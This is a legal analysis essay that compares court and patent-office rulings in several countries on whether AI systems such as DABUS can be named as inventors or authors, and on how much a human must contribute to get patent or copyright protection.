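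New Zealand came closest to testing whether a judge should accept machine inventors when a statute's wording doesn't rule them out. Its Patents Act dates from 2013, so nobody could tell Thaler that the lawmakers lived before AI. Earlier New Zealand Acts had referred to the "person" claiming to be the true and first inventor. The 2013 Act dropped that phrase and defined an inventor as the "actual deviser". Elliott argued that this change made the definition "person independent".

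Justice Palmer accepted much of this. He said the Act's text, unlike that of the earlier Acts, was wide enough to include an AI. The section on who may receive a patent, read naturally, suggested a human inventor, as did several other sections, but none was conclusive. The Act's purpose could support either side. Patents might encourage people to invest in inventive machines, but he didn't see how naming a machine as the inventor would affect that.

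Justice Palmer decided the case on the history of the Act. During the reform, which ran from 2000 to 2013, people who commented on a 2004 draft complained that "true and first inventor" could include somebody who had only brought an invention into the country. The ministry recommended a defined term to exclude these importers. The note that accompanied the Bill in 2008 gave the same explanation, and nobody mentioned machines. Justice Palmer concluded that it would be inappropriate for a court to expand the definition, and that this was a step for Parliament.

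This arguably sets Thaler an impossible test, because lawmakers seldom announce that they are including something they haven't thought about. Courts also regularly apply old words to new things. Under a New Zealand statute, legislation "applies to circumstances as they arise", and in 2020 the country's Supreme Court relied on that provision when it held that the word "object" in the Copyright Act includes a digital file. But in that case the history of the law and the country's treaty obligations supported the wider meaning, whereas in Thaler's case the new wording was known to have been adopted to narrow the class of inventors.

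Japan's courts explained more fully why a legislature should decide. Thaler filed there in August 2020 and described DABUS, in the space for the inventor's name, as an AI that had "autonomously invented this invention". The Japan Patent Office ordered him to name a natural person. He refused, the office rejected the application in October 2021, and he sued. According to WIPO, he argued that the Patent Act's definition of an invention covers inventions by AI and that applications for these don't need an inventor's name.

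The Tokyo District Court ruled against Thaler in May 2024. It said that if a machine could be an inventor, Japanese law would give no basis for deciding whether the right to the patent belonged to the owner of the software, the owner of the hardware or someone else involved. The Intellectual Property High Court dismissed his appeal in January 2025, holding that under the Patent Act the right to a patent arises only when a natural person makes an invention. It accepted that the lawmakers had not had AI inventions in mind, but didn't think this allowed judges to fill the gap. In its view, whether machine-made inventions should get patents, and whether these should be the same patents that human inventors get, called for a wide debate about the effects on society, and judges could not settle those questions by interpreting the existing Act.

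The best reason for leaving the matter to legislatures is that if machines can invent, somebody has to decide who owns the results, how long protection should last, and what counts as obvious once everyone in a field has a similar machine. A court hearing one application for a food container can accept or reject it, but it can't write the rest of the rules.

In India, Thaler cited a 2021 report in which a committee of the upper house of Parliament recommended creating "a separate category of rights" for AI and AI-related inventions. Meena answered that a recommendation doesn't change the law. The report arguably hurt Thaler's case anyway, because a separate category is only necessary if the existing one doesn't cover those inventions.

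Borthakur accepts that the order's reading of the 1970 Act is correct, but argues that courts in one country after another have treated the dispute as a narrow matter of interpretation and so have avoided saying how patent law should respond to AI. India, meanwhile, promotes AI as a source of growth but lacks coherent patent rules for AI inventions. This is a fair criticism of Indian policy, but less so of a patent official, who has no power to create new rights. Borthakur doesn't claim that patents for such inventions would necessarily be good.

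The UK Supreme Court endorsed Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing's view that the 1977 Act "will have to be amended" if machines' inventions are to be patentable. Judges can make this argument in any country where the legislature writes the patent law, but its importance depends on the statute. The US court hardly needed it because the statutory definition was clear, whereas the New Zealand ruling rested almost entirely on it. Because the argument concerns who should decide, it would no longer apply once a legislature had decided.

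### The appeals in New Zealand, Canada, South Korea and China

Thaler appealed the New Zealand decision, and *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 16 February that the Court of Appeal would hear the case the following week. The wording of New Zealand's statute is more favourable to him than that of any other statute in these cases. Justice Palmer also did not decide whether owning DABUS would entitle Thaler to the patent, because the case didn't require it.

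Canada's process has been slower. The patent office objected to the application in November 2021, and Thaler replied the next year that he owned DABUS and therefore its output. After a review by the Patent Appeal Board, the Commissioner of Patents refused the application on 5 June 2025, ruling that an inventor must be a natural person. Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court. According to GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent* (2025), he argues that the meaning of "inventor" should evolve, and he wants the court to declare that DABUS qualifies and that he owns the resulting rights. WIPO's August 2026 survey reports the appeal but no judgment.

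In South Korea, the Seoul Administrative Court ruled against Stephen Thaler in June 2023, and the Seoul High Court did the same in May 2024. He then appealed to the Supreme Court.

In China, Thaler has challenged the patent office's decision before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, and ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule* describes the case as still pending. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that new examination guidelines, in effect since 1 January 2026, require an inventor to be a natural person and bar applicants from listing an AI's name. This makes his position harder. Elsewhere he can argue that the rules were written before AI inventorship became an issue, but the Chinese office wrote this one with AI in mind. The rule comes from the office, however, rather than from legislation.

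China's Supreme People's Court has addressed what a human being must contribute to count as an inventor. Chinese law defines an inventor as anyone who makes "creative contributions to the substantive features" of an invention, and Eagle IP's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Public Decision Defining China's Inventorship Standard* notes that hardly anyone had litigated what this means. The court held that the "substantive features" used to identify the inventor are not the same as those used to decide whether the invention is inventive. Inventorship depends on whether a natural person made a substantive technical contribution to the process of inventing. The factors Eagle IP lists are how the person took part, how deeply, and with what creative input. Inventiveness is judged by comparing the finished invention with what already existed.

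This general test could help some people who invent with AI. An engineer who frames the problem, rejects the machine's bad designs and reworks a promising one has taken part in the process, even if the machine first suggested the feature that makes the invention new. Somebody who types one request and files for a patent on the answer would be able to show a much smaller contribution. ip fray expects future cases to test how much human contribution is enough.

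## The case for human authors only in copyright

US patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Federal Circuit decided Thaler's patent case on that definition. The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so in the case over Thaler's attempt to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, judges had to work out from the rest of the Act what Congress meant by the word. They concluded that an author must be a human being, and in March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review the case.

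### The Copyright Office and the district court

Copyright doesn't depend on registration, which in the United States matters mainly for lawsuits. The owner of an American work generally can't sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. In his application, Thaler described the picture as "created autonomously by machine" and claimed the copyright through "ownership of the machine". The Office refused to register it in August 2019 because no human had created it.

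Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, as he recounts in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his later request for a Supreme Court hearing. He agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in statute or case law. In his second request he added that companies can already be authors of works made for hire. The Office's Review Board issued the final refusal on 14 February 2022. It accepted Thaler's statement that the machine had worked alone, and it rejected the work-for-hire claim because he had no contract with the machine.

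Thaler sued in the federal district court in Washington. Judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Copyright Office on 18 August 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She relied on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright. The photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light, so the photograph expressed his own idea even though a camera had produced it.

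Judge Howell also cited three cases about works attributed to nonhuman creators. One appeals court had denied copyright in a garden because its form came from nature, and another had held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. In the third case, the publishers of a book attributed its words to celestial beings, but the court upheld the copyright because people had chosen the questions and arranged the answers. Howell could not look for a similar human contribution in Thaler's case, since she was reviewing the Office's decision on the facts he had given it.

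Some of her other reasons are weaker. She thought the Copyright Act of 1909 had clearly limited copyright to human creators because it referred to a "person", but in statutes that word often includes companies. She also said that machines don't need encouragement to create. Al-Sharieh (2025), in *Copyright Denied for Generative AI*, objects that copyright also encourages the companies that pay for and distribute creative work. Abbott makes much the same argument about patents. Al-Sharieh accepts that nobody yet has evidence to show whether protecting AI output would serve the public or discourage human authors.

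### How the D.C. Circuit read the Copyright Act

Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion relied only on the Copyright Act. The Copyright Office had argued that the Constitution also requires human authors, but the judges did not decide that question. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Congress could protect AI-generated works. Al-Sharieh had worried that Judge Howell's reasoning implied it could not.

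Judge Millett began with the Act's rule that copyright "vests initially in the author", which means the author owns it from the moment the work exists. Because a machine can't own property, she concluded that it can't be an author under the Act. The patent courts reasoned similarly about entitlement to a patent.

She then turned to the term of copyright, which ordinarily runs from the author's death. The Copyright Office keeps records of authors' deaths so that it can tell when copyrights expire. Machines don't have lives in this sense. Under the Act, an author's right to cancel certain copyright transfers also passes to the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren, and machines don't have families.

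Several other provisions also suggested that an author must be human. A transfer of copyright needs a document signed by the owner, and a machine has no legal capacity to sign one. The Act protects unpublished works regardless of the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither. Two authors create a joint work only if they intend to merge their contributions into a single whole, and machines "do not intend anything". The Act also consistently treats machines as tools. For example, it assumes that a computer has an owner who can have it repaired.

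Some of these provisions are stronger evidence than others. The signature rule applies to the copyright's owner, who may not be the author, so it adds little to the point about ownership. The provision on heirs shows that Congress expected authors to have families, but many do not. Judge Millett accepted that no single provision states a condition every author must meet. She accepted this even for ownership, because nineteenth-century law recognised married women as authors but barred them from owning copyrights.

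She argued that the provisions have to be read together. Humans have all the attributes that the Act associates with authors, and machines have none. This is a sensible way to read a statute, and it makes a human author much the more natural reading, but it doesn't show that Congress considered machines that work alone and decided they couldn't be authors.

The court also relied on what people understood "author" to mean in 1976. Ten years earlier, the head of the Copyright Office had told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether the author was basically human. The Office's 1973 manual required a work to owe its origin to "a human agent". In 1974 Congress set up a commission on new technology and copyright, which later compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter. Judge Millett inferred that Congress had adopted the settled understanding that an author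 is human.

However, the commission published its final report in 1978, two years after the Act. It also assumed that a computer does only what somebody directs it to do, which Thaler denies about his machine. In *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler (2026) added that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the court's reasoning, because the court interpreted the statute itself and used the Office's practice as evidence of what "author" meant.

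### Companies as authors

The Act lets a company count as an author, even though a company, like a machine, has no lifespan, children or nationality in the human sense. Judge Millett relied heavily on the word "considered" in the work-for-hire provision, under which the employer is "considered" the author. In her reading, a human employee creates the work and the law immediately passes the status of author to the employer. She thought that if Congress had wanted companies to be authors in the ordinary sense, it would have written that the employer "is" the author.

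Thaler's reply brief identified two definitions that seem to contradict this. One covers published works whose authors are "legal entities" with headquarters in the United States. So Congress used "author" by itself for organisations at least once, and Judge Millett was wrong to suggest that it had carefully avoided doing so. But those organisations may be authors only because the work-for-hire provision makes them so, and a machine is not a legal entity in any case.

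*“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight* (Crouch, 2026) calls the definition of an anonymous work a "textual puzzle". Congress defined it as a work on whose copies "no natural person is identified as author", which seems odd if every author is a natural person. Thaler's quotation leaves out the reference to copies. The full definition is about the name printed on the work. A novel published without the writer's name still has a human writer, so the definition fits the court's reading that authors must be human well enough.

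Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire because the machine was his employee for the purposes of copyright. He pointed to his total control over it, since control is one factor courts consider in deciding who is an employee. The D.C. Circuit answered that a human must create even a work made for hire. Judge Howell had earlier noted that the Act describes an employee as acting within "his or her employment", and that the other kind of work for hire requires a signed agreement. The argument about control also works against Thaler, because greater control makes the machine look more like a tool and him more like the author.

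Judge Howell said Thaler had put "the cart before the horse" by arguing about who owned the copyright before showing that there was one. Al-Sharieh questions this, arguing that the human creator of a work made for hire does little except enable a company to take the rights, so requiring a human seems to be a formality. This is a fair argument for changing the law, but under the present Act somebody still has to create a protected work before an employer can own it.

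### The claim that Thaler was the author

In the district court, Thaler said for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI", which gave him a basis for claiming to be the author himself. But a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the information the agency had, and Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously. Judge Howell therefore refused to consider the new claim.

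On appeal, Thaler challenged that refusal in one sentence of his opening brief, saying the district judge had misunderstood the record. The D.C. Circuit held that this bare assertion was not enough to preserve the argument, so it did not decide whether a person who builds and runs an image generator is the author of its pictures.

Thaler disputes this account. He says he told the Office only that the picture lacked "traditional" human authorship, and that he also told it he was the machine's user and programmer. He correctly notes that the phrase "without any creative contribution from a human actor" came from the Review Board, but he himself described the picture as "created autonomously by machine." In his petition, he also gave the lack of factual disputes as a reason to hear the case. He wanted the facts to be simple enough for a test case, but he also wanted credit for a human contribution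 if the test case failed.

Judge Millett stressed that people can still get copyright in works they make with AI, as long as the author is a human being, such as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". *Human Authors at the Center of Copyright?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blogs, concluded that the requirement would have little practical effect. That may be an underestimate because, as Judge Millett acknowledged, the Copyright Office has also refused some applications that named a human author, and how much that person must contribute is a separate dispute.

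### Whether the picture was original

In *Originality Without Authorship*, Nanda and Subramanian criticise the American courts for taking the issues in the wrong order, a point they credit to an article by Atilla. In their view, a court should decide whether a work is original, then who its author is, and then who owns it. The American courts instead let the absence of a human author settle originality as well. India's Copyright Office separated these issues when it considered the same picture, accepting that the work could be original but refusing to register DABUS as its author.

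This criticism applies better to Judge Howell's ruling than to the D.C. Circuit's. She made human creativity the core requirement of copyright, although the Supreme Court had said in 1991 that the core requirement was originality and that the necessary level of creativity was "extremely low". The D.C. Circuit decided the case on authorship alone and did not hold that the picture was unoriginal.

That was a defensible shortcut, because the Act protects "original works of authorship" and a work must meet both requirements. The two are also hard to separate, because American courts since *Sarony* have described originality as coming from the author's own conception. But the shortcut left open whether the picture was original. A later court that accepts a human author for an AI-generated picture will still have to decide which parts of it are original, with little help from these rulings.

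### Thaler's petition to the Supreme Court

The D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and none of its judges asked for a vote on the request. Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court on 9 October, with Abbott as his lead lawyer. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, Lawrence Lessig and other academics supported him in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

The petition's textual argument relies on the Act's list of things copyright can't protect, which includes ideas and methods of operation but not works made by machines. Like Thaler's argument about silence in the patent statutes, this proves little, because the list matters only once a work qualifies as one of "authorship."

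Thaler also accused the Copyright Office of judging how people make their art. In 2017 the Supreme Court refused to consider a designer's "methods, purposes, and reasons" when deciding whether copyright covered a design. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) answered that the 2017 case was about decorative features on useful objects and had nothing to do with who can be an author.

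Thaler had more support for his argument about chance and accident. In 1951 an appeals court said that a copyist who is startled by a clap of thunder and makes a distinctive variation by accident may adopt it and hold the copyright. Photographers also get copyright in pictures they took by being in the right place at the right time. Thaler said that if he took photographs at random all day, he would be the author of every one, so it made no sense to require more control from people who use AI.

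This is a good objection to requiring close control over the output, but it doesn't support Thaler's claim. The copyist and the photographers presented the results as their own. As the Department of Justice pointed out, none of the photographers in the cases he cited had named the camera as the sole author.

In the petition, Thaler repeated the accession argument from the patent cases and cited a sixth-century Irish king's supposed ruling that a copy belongs to its book as a calf belongs to its cow. Patently-O's *Human Authorship Requirement for AI-Generated Works* (2025) calls the theory novel in copyright law and says the Copyright Act severely undercuts it by giving initial ownership to the author. The Department of Justice argued that owning the machine might make Thaler the owner of a printed copy of the picture, but that under the Act this doesn't give him the right to stop others from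 reproducing it.

Finally, Thaler argued that courts should read old copyright laws in light of new technology, and quoted a 1968 Supreme Court case in support. Judge Millett had quoted the same case for the opposite point, that Congress should decide how to accommodate new technology.

### The Supreme Court's refusal

The Department of Justice filed its brief on 23 January 2026. Thaler had asked whether copyright can cover AI output made without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a person. The government narrowed the question to whether the Copyright Office could refuse to register an image for which nobody had identified a human author. It noted that no appeals court had ruled the other way and that the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (Crouch, 2026) observed that the brief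 kept to the wording of the statute and avoided the debate over innovation. The brief also left open the harder questions about people who create with AI.

Thaler replied that appeals courts could hardly have disagreed yet, because his was the first published refusal of its kind. He said artists and companies needed an answer immediately. The Supreme Court denied the petition on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2026).

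The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case was not a ruling on the merits. The Court takes a case only if at least four of its nine justices want to hear it. A refusal sets no precedent and doesn't mean that the justices agree with the lower court. They may have thought the case too unusual or the issue too new.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling remains in force, and Thaler's claim is over. The ruling binds the federal district court in Washington, but appeals courts elsewhere may disagree with it. So far they have shown little sign of it, and the judges in the garden case had already held in 2011 that authors must be human.

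### The Prague ruling

Czech law is more explicit than American law, because its copyright statute defines the author as the natural person who created the work. Prague's municipal court (Městský soud v Praze) applied that definition to an AI-generated image in its judgment (*Rozsudek*) of 11 October 2023. The claimant said he had asked an AI system for a picture of two parties signing a business contract, showing only their hands. He emailed the picture to a law firm, which put it on its website without his consent. He sued to have the court declare him the author and order the firm to take the picture down.

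Unlike Thaler, this man claimed to be the author himself. Both sides agreed that an AI system had made the picture, and the judge held that the system could not be its author. The claimant had to show that the picture came from his own prompt. At the hearing the judge warned him that he needed to prove who had given the prompt and what it was. He had no evidence except his own statement. Since only an author can bring this kind of claim, the judge dismissed the case.

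The judge added, although the decision didn't require it, that the picture was not a protected work because it was not the unique result of a natural person's creative activity. He said the prompt was at most a theme or an idea, which Czech copyright law doesn't protect.

Later accounts have blurred this distinction. Al-Sharieh cites the additional remarks as the reason for the refusal. *Artificial intelligence cannot create an author's work, the court stated* (Fučík, 2024) reports that the judgment is final because nobody appealed, but it also quotes the judge as saying that the prompt "was proven", which is the reverse of what the judgment states. The law firm CMS considers the ruling's importance limited because the claimant lost mainly because he failed to prove his case.

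The claimant would have lost for lack of proof under almost any rule about AI. Someone who drew the hands in pencil would also lose without evidence of having done so. If the claimant had kept a record of his prompt, the judge would have had to decide whether writing it made him the author. The judge's remarks suggest that he would have said no.

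## The middle view in patents: name the person who caused the invention

The Prague judge doubted that writing a prompt could make anyone an author. German and Swiss courts have been more generous to the people involved in patent cases. They require an inventor to be human, but they accept that an invention made by a machine can still have an inventor. The applicant can name the person who trained the system, started it or recognized that its output was valuable.

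Thaler brought the cases to establish that no human invented the container. Naming the person who caused the invention gives up that claim, and Thaler asked for this only as a fallback.

### Thaler's four requests in Germany

Thaler filed the German application for the container on 17 October 2019 and wrote on the inventor form that an AI had created it independently. The patent office refused the application. He appealed to the Federal Patent Court with four requests in order of preference, and in November 2021 the court granted only the last. The head of the patent office appealed against that decision, and Thaler appealed against the refusal of the other three requests. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed both appeals on 11 June.

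Thaler's main request was to name DABUS as the inventor, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler, PhD". The judges refused because an inventor must be able to hold rights, as the European Patent Office had also held. German law gives inventors a right to the patent and a personal right to recognition. Since 1936 these rights have belonged first to the human inventor, so even a company can't be their first holder.

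Thaler wanted to name no inventor if he couldn't name DABUS. The judges answered that the statute requires a name, and they saw no need for an exception because an applicant who used AI can still identify a human inventor.

Thaler then offered to name himself, as long as the first page of the description also stated: "The present invention was created by an artificial intelligence called DABUS." The judges refused this too, because the law requires the inventor to be named unambiguously, and a reader couldn't tell whether the sentence meant that Thaler had used DABUS as a tool or that he wasn't the inventor. They added that it was too early to amend the description in this way, because nobody had yet asked the office to examine the application.

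The wording that succeeded named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had "prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". "Prompted" comes from a translation on the Artificial Inventor Project's website. The German verb in the Bundesgerichtshof's *DABUS* (2024) is *veranlassen*, to cause or bring about, which doesn't imply that he typed a prompt. The judges thought the wording made it clear enough that DABUS was only a means Thaler had used. They called the addition legally irrelevant and said the patent office could disregard it when entering the data.

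The two versions that named Thaler differ very little. Both mention the machine, but in one the machine creates the invention, and in the other Thaler causes the machine to create it. The ruling also settled a disagreement within the Federal Patent Court, where another panel had dismissed his appeal over the beacon in Bundespatentgericht (2023).

### How much the human must contribute in Germany

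The Federal Court of Justice already had a generous test for co-inventorship, under which a person's contribution doesn't have to be inventive by itself. In a 2020 case about an artificial heart valve, the court had said that judges exclude only contributions that made no real difference to the solution and work done on another person's instructions. Applying this test to AI, the court held that a human contribution is enough if it "significantly influenced the overall success". An applicant who believes that the AI did most of the work can therefore still truthfully name a human inventor.

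The judges also relied on the claim that, as far as science knew in 2024, no system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. That is hard to dispute, since people build and start even very independent systems. But it proves less than the court needed, because preparing a system in general isn't the same as significantly influencing the design of one container.

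The court didn't decide whether making, owning or possessing the system is enough to make someone the inventor, or whether the inventor needs a closer connection to the result. Its examples of a closer connection were special programming or training, starting the search that produced the solution, and checking and choosing among the system's proposals.

The Artificial Inventor Project describes the ruling as holding that AI-generated inventions are patentable and that a human inventor "need only cause an invention to be made". The judges did not go that far. They expressly left open whether the use of AI could prevent an invention from having an inventive step. They also required the human to have a significant influence on the invention, so a minor contribution to causing it, such as paying for DABUS's electricity, would not be enough.

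The court also did not find that Thaler really was the inventor. German officials don't normally check whether an applicant has named the right person. Anyone else who claims to be the true inventor has to demand transfer of the application and a correction of the name in separate proceedings. The ruling is therefore a much better guide to what an applicant may write on the form than to who would win a dispute.

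The project also lists Germany among the countries that have granted its applications, but the 2022 grant was for a utility model, a lesser form of protection than a patent. The patent application has gone back to the office for examination.

### The Swiss ruling

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, looked more closely at what Thaler had done. His Swiss application covered both the container and the beacon. He again asked to name DABUS as the inventor, or failing that nobody, or failing that himself. The court held a public hearing in October 2024 and then took further evidence, including a declaration from Thaler about how DABUS had produced the inventions. On 26 June 2025 it told the Swiss patent office to continue examining the application with Thaler as the inventor.

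Swiss law requires the inventor's first name, surname and place of residence, which the judges thought only a human could have. As in New Zealand, the wording had changed in an awkward way. The German text of the Swiss Act referred to the "person of the inventor" until a 1976 amendment removed "person", but the court found no sign that lawmakers had meant to admit non-human inventors. It thought Thaler was justified in asking for a reading that took account of modern technology, but people still take part in inventing with AI and may want their names on the patent.

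The judges then asked which person that should be. Some Swiss and German scholars favour whoever combines the data and designs the method for collecting it, and others favour the user who gives the system a problem. According to the court, most favour the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found this view plausible and rejected the idea that investing in the system makes someone an inventor. But they largely left open which contribution is necessary, and said only that a person who makes several relevant ones is likely to be at least a co-inventor.

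Nobody disputed that Thaler had helped to supply DABUS with data and train it. The patent office insisted that the machine couldn't have produced the inventions without further human help, but it didn't identify that help. The court also left this question open and held that Thaler had done enough to count as the inventor, because he had also received the finished solutions and recognised that they deserved protection.

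The evidence for that last finding is thin. The court inferred that Thaler had recognised an invention from his declaration that DABUS converted its chains of ideas into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". But forwarding a text doesn't require much recognition, and Thaler's British statement had credited DABUS with recognising the invention. According to the same statement, DABUS's training wasn't specific to these inventions, so his other two contributions may have had little to do with the container or the beacon.

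The Swiss and German courts reached nearly the same result, but the Swiss judges didn't expressly follow the German ruling. They relied on Swiss law and academic writing, and cited the German ruling only in a list of decisions upholding refusals. They also went further than the German judges, who had decided that Thaler could name himself as the inventor, by deciding that he was an inventor.

Thaler had argued that he should count as the inventor because he owned the software, but the court ruled for him on other grounds. Because he got only his third choice, the court treated him as having won one sixth of the case and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in costs. The Swiss office did not appeal, according to the Artificial Inventor Project.

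This approach hasn't succeeded everywhere. Thaler filed new British applications, split off from the original ones, that named him as the inventor because he had caused the inventions. The High Court ruled against him in 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused to hear a further appeal. A similar attempt failed at the European Patent Office in February 2026 (decision T 0528/25).

### Conception and the American guidance

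American law also requires a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal*, but its test depends on what that person had in mind. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning the person who formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A "general goal or research plan" isn't enough. The person must know every feature in the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiments.

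In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on inventions made with the help of AI. For these inventions it adopted a test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case. Under that test, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must not be insignificant compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what is already known. When one engineer had used an AI system, examiners could use the test to ask whether the engineer had contributed enough.

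A new director, John Squires, withdrew that guidance in full on 28 November 2025. In the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), he explained that the *Pannu* test applies only between people. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so the test doesn't apply when one person works with AI. The office now treats AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", like laboratory equipment or research databases. It cites an 1853 Supreme Court case about Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the Court said that Morse was no less an inventor for taking advice from the best sources.

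The two sets of guidance rest on the same court decisions. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to the new administration and say that examiners are supposed to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. But read literally, the new test could be harder on someone working alone with AI, because a sole inventor must have conceived everything the patent claims, while a joint inventor needs to have made only a significant contribution. The difference may not show during examination, because the office generally presumes that applicants have named the right people. It does tell examiners to reject any application that names a machine as an inventor.

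*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a law journal article, calls treating AI as a tool a "legal fiction" that merges the question of who conceived the invention with the question of who may be named as its inventor on the patent. The law firm Sterne Kessler's version of the article accepts comparing AI to laboratory equipment when the AI only verifies a person's idea, but not when it supplies a molecule's structure or the method of making it. The criticism is fair, since Morse gathered information from others and then had to work out a telegraph. But the patent office still requires the user to have conceived the invention, and hasn't said that using AI is enough to make someone an inventor.

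The patent office's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and judges have not yet ruled on this approach, according to an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, summarised in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026).

### An engineer and a bracket

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a drone bracket that weighs less than 30 grams and can carry five kilograms. The system returns one design, a hollow lattice unlike any earlier bracket. The engineer prints it, hangs weights from it and finds that it works.

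In Germany the engineer's employer could name the engineer on the form, and the office would accept it. If somebody later disputed this, the engineer could point to starting the search and checking the result. Both resemble activities that the Federal Court of Justice mentioned, though it did not say whether they are enough. The company that built the AI might claim a share, but its influence on this bracket is less direct. The engineer has a better case in Switzerland, because the engineer set the problem and recognised the solution.

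The engineer would probably not be the inventor under American law, because the weight and load limits are a goal and the lattice came from the machine. Testing a finished design shows that it works but doesn't supply the idea. The engineer could argue that an AI is legally an instrument, so reading its answer is like reading a measurement, and that the complete idea formed in the engineer's mind on reading it. But if a court accepted this, almost anyone who typed a goal and understood the answer would have conceived an invention, and the rule that a goal isn't enough would have little effect.

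The answer could change if the engineer did more. Suppose the first bracket cracks near the screw holes and the engineer works out a new curved joint. The engineer has conceived the joint and could patent it if it meets the other requirements. A claim to the whole lattice with the new joint is harder to justify. Under the 2024 guidance, the joint might have been a significant enough contribution. Under the 2025 guidance, the engineer must have conceived the entire combination, most of which came from the machine.

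A detailed prompt can also help someone qualify as the inventor. In Nixon Peabody's example of a useful prompt, as 商傳媒 reports it, the user gives the AI genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet set conditions. Someone who only asks for every possible treatment in the data would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

These differences matter to a company that wants to patent the bracket in both countries. An American application that relies on the filing date of a German one must name the same person, or at least one human inventor in common. But the engineer who is acceptable on the German form may not qualify as an inventor in the United States.

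### Whether the inventor must understand the solution

The main objection to a causal test is that it could credit someone who understood nothing about the solution. The engineer might have no idea why the lattice is so strong, and a marketing manager could have typed the same request. Switzerland's specialist patent court said in 2018 that an inventor recognises the inventive idea and develops it, through creative work, into a technical instruction. That seems to require more than sending a request and reading the reply.

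The usual reply is that patent law rewards the result, however the inventor reached it. The Swiss judges pointed out that people can patent inventions they made by chance. The German judges and Justice Beach in Australia said the inventor's thinking doesn't affect the inventive step. If the application explains how to make the bracket, the public learns the same thing whether or not the engineer could have designed it.

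This is a good reason to allow a patent on the bracket but a weaker reason to name the engineer as its inventor. Someone who spills a chemical at least has to notice that the stain repels water. The scholarly view that the Swiss judges found plausible also requires the inventor to recognise the invention, but that may take little effort if the AI system itself identifies its design as new and useful. The German test excludes an assistant who presses a button on someone else's orders, but the court left open whether owning the machine could be enough. If it were, the objection to naming the owner would be very strong, because the owner might never have seen the bracket.

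American law has a stricter rule for plants. According to the USPTO, someone who finds a new plant, recognises that it is unique and reproduces it can't patent it unless they also helped create it. By that standard, recognising the lattice would not be enough either.

### Attacks on patents in American courts

A company accused of infringing a patent can argue that the patent is invalid and demand records of how the owner used AI. Nixon Peabody expects such companies to argue often that no human conceived the invention. So far, there is no known American case from 2025 or 2026 in which someone challenged a patent on that ground.

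Lawyers who warn about this risk rely on *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case unrelated to AI that the Federal Circuit decided on 2 April 2026. Fortress, a fencing manufacturer, had named its owner and an employee as the inventors. Baker Botts' *Patent Invalidity Due to Incorrect Inventorship* recounts that the company later acknowledged that two people who worked for a supplier, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, were also inventors. It added Lin but could not find Huang.

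A court can correct the list of inventors only after giving notice and a hearing to everyone concerned. Huang was one of those people and couldn't be reached, so the court couldn't make the correction and held the patents invalid. The Federal Circuit called this a question of first impression, according to Law360's *Patent Invalid For Failing To Name Unreachable Inventor, Appeals Court Agrees* (2026). It also rejected the argument that naming at least one true inventor is enough.

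*Who Invented That?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, applies the ruling to a patent whose listed human inventors turn out to have conceived nothing because an AI did all the work. Unlike Huang, who might eventually have turned up, an AI can't be added to the list of inventors. The paper concludes that such a patent apparently couldn't be saved. This seems right if a court agrees that no human conceived the invention.

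Sterne Kessler extends the argument to inventions that an AI only partly conceived, arguing that if the AI made a significant contribution, the list of inventors may be wrong and impossible to correct. This is less convincing, because Fortress left out someone the law recognises as an inventor, while a patent that omits only the AI does not. The owner's greater difficulty would be proving that the humans conceived enough of the invention.

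Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the entire patent, including claims that people did contribute to. The evidence may also be unclear. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes development records that show plenty of human activity but not which person conceived the invention. Crowell advises companies to document human contributions as they happen. Accurate records would help the engineer who redesigned the joint, but records of the engineer who only typed the goal and tested the answer would help the company attacking the patent.

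## The middle view in copyright: credit the person behind the output

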